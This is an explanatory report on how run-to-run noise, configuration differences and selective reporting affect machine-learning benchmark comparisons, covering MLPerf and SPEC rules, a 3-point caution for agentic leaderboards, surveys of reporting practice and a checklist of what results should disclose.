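The question-level method assumes that the noise affects each question independently. Random token sampling usually meets this assumption, but a new training seed or a tight memory limit can make a model better or worse at many questions at once. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seeds and found statistically significant differences more often than chance would produce on the nq test, and less often on HellaSwag.

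Researchers can use this assumption to check for configuration effects. If average scores vary much more across configurations than question-level noise predicts, something is probably raising or lowering the scores on many questions together.

### Reporting every run, and MLPerf's rules

Publishing every run keeps readers from being misled by a selected one. If the standard deviation across runs is 1.5 points, the best of nine runs is on average 2.2 points above the model's mean. A laboratory that compares its best of nine runs with a single run of an equally good model would therefore see an average lead of 2.2 points.

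Pham and colleagues suggest adding runs until a statistical test finds a significant difference, and giving up after a large number, such as 30. This saves computing time, but each repeated test is another chance of a false positive. Someone who tests at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of runs will wrongly find a difference between equal methods about 19% of the time. Fixing the number of runs beforehand avoids this problem, as does using a test that accounts for repeated testing.

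MLPerf Training, a hardware benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train a model to a quality target set in advance. Configurations are therefore compared on speed rather than accuracy. Run-to-run variation still matters, because one run may reach the target after fewer epochs than another. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) reports that the number of epochs varied considerably for a program that learns to play Go, even with the same seed.

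Under MLPerf's original rules, entrants ran vision tasks five times and other tasks ten times. MLPerf dropped the fastest and slowest runs and averaged the rest. The designers chose these numbers so that 90% of entries from the same system would be within 5% of each other for vision tasks and 10% for other tasks. They also set quality targets near the best published results, partly because scores vary more early in training.

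Later rounds varied the number of runs more widely. For version 3.0, Dell Technologies lists a minimum of three runs for the large language model and 40 for medical image segmentation. These minimums depend on the variance of the results, the cost of a run and the likelihood that training reaches its target, as Dell Technologies explains for another version. Cost can therefore keep the number of runs low even when more would be useful.

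MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* still describes dropping the extreme results and averaging the rest. It puts the remaining variation at very roughly ±2.5% for imaging benchmarks and ±5% for others, so a 3% lead in a language benchmark is weak evidence of a faster system. If an entry reaches the target in fewer epochs than the reference version with the same hyperparameters, MLCommons adjusts the result to the expected number of epochs so that a lucky training run doesn't make the hardware look faster.

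Every entry comes with its code, training logs and a description of the system, including the number and type of chips, the network, the operating system and the library versions. SPEC, which sets standard tests of processor speed, also requires testers to describe all conditions that affect performance. In its 2026 benchmark, testers report either the median of three runs of each program or the slower of two, so they can't choose to report the fastest run.

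### The 3-point rule for agentic benchmarks

Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 percentage points on agentic benchmarks until the configuration is "documented and matched". The advice comes from its experiments with resource limits, where Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores differed by just under 2 points across the moderate range of limits. Anthropic puts ordinary binomial confidence intervals at another 1 to 2 points.

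Anthropic gives no formula for its 3-point figure, but it is plausible. If the moderate range contained three or four settings, a spread of just under 2 points would correspond to a τ of about 1. Two laboratories with unmatched settings would then need a gap of about 2.8 points (1.96 × 1.4), even with unlimited runs. The observed spread also includes noise between runs, so the true τ could be smaller.

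A gap above 3 points can still come from configuration or chance. Anthropic measured a 6-point difference between its strictest and loosest settings, so a 5-point lead could come entirely from the limits if only one laboratory enforced them. Ordinary noise can also exceed 1 to 2 points. For a model that solves about 75% of tasks, a simple 95% interval of ±2 points requires around 1,800 attempts, or 20 at each of the benchmark's 89 tasks. With five attempts at each task, the interval is about ±4 points, so a 3-point gap may be due to chance even when the configurations match.

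The rule is too strict in other cases. Many runs of two models under the same limits can establish a gap of 2 points. On SWE-bench, which needs less memory, a fivefold increase in memory changed Anthropic's scores by only 1.54 points. Terminal-Bench's maintainers reset the limits in version 4.0 so that they would rarely affect scores, so a figure from version 2.0 may overstate the effect of limits in the newer version.

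The rule therefore works best as a rough guide for comparing results on coding benchmarks that run in containers, when entrants may have used different limits. It has little bearing on multiple-choice tests, which don't use containers. It also doesn't cover faults in hosting software, such as a single ignored setting that once lowered Azure's score on a mathematics test by 13 points.

### What researchers report

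In February 2020, Pham and colleagues emailed a survey to 19,333 people who had contributed to deep learning projects on GitHub and received 901 valid replies. Of these respondents, 63.4% did not know that runs with fixed seeds can differ, and another 20.4% were unsure. People with more experience were no more likely to know this. Only 10.4% of respondents expected differences of 2 points or more. The response rate was about 5%, so the respondents may not have been typical.

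Pham and colleagues also examined 225 papers that trained and evaluated deep learning systems, from 11 leading conferences in 2019 and 2020. Only 19.5% of the papers used repeated runs. Thirty-three of the papers reported improvements of less than 2.9 points using networks that the researchers had also tested, and 23 of those 33 reported no repeated runs.

The 2.9-point standard is strict because it is a worst case on a small test set. On the full test set, the difference between two single runs of that network would probably have to be about 0.8 points to be significant. One of the published improvements that Pham and colleagues question is 0.8 points, so it is borderline.

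More recent reviews cover other kinds of papers, so they can't show whether the share has risen. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that their creators rarely used statistical tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports from that review that 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) found that 26 studies used one replication, the most common number, while six used 100.

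Individual papers from 2026 vary just as much in how they report runs. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) gives the mean and variance of 16 independent runs. *ReproRepo* (2026), which tests how well AI agents find reproducibility problems, lists each of its three runs along with their mean and standard deviation. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports single runs, which it calls common practice because a full pre-training run is often too expensive to repeat. It instead checks whether the same trends appear with different model sizes and numbers of workers. This is a sensible substitute, because a method no better than its rival would win in eight out of eight independent settings only once in 256 times.

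Conferences already ask for much of this information. A checklist reprinted in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) tells authors to state which factors their error bars capture, how they calculated them, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. Its examples include the initial weights and the train/test split, but not the GPU type or library version. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that such checklists rely on authors' own reports and that nobody checks whether the error bars come from real runs.

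Error bars on a leaderboard may leave out part of the uncertainty. Wang criticises the confidence intervals in the Terminal-Bench paper because they cover only the variation between repeated runs, not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Such intervals can support a claim about those particular tasks, but not about command-line work in general. Wang recommends that leaderboards publish the result for every question, ideally with several answers to each.

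### What a result should disclose

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) sets a minimum that includes the number of runs, the seeds, the hardware, the tuning procedure and the code. Comparing results across configurations takes somewhat more:

- The score of every run, and the rule for choosing how many to do. Readers can then calculate σ and see that nobody picked the best run.
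- What changed between runs, and whether the error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error. With nine runs, one is three times the other.
- The type and number of GPUs, the number format, the batch size, and the versions of the libraries and serving program. Others need these to match the configuration or to vary it on purpose.
- The host, exact model version and test dates for a hosted model, because the company can change its software without changing the model's name.
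- The sampling settings, reasoning effort and output limit, since a host's defaults can lower the average score.
- For agentic tests, the guaranteed resources, the level at which the machine kills a program, the time limit, the network access and the scoring of crashed attempts. These can change the task itself.
- The mark on every item in every run, so that other researchers can pair the results with their own.
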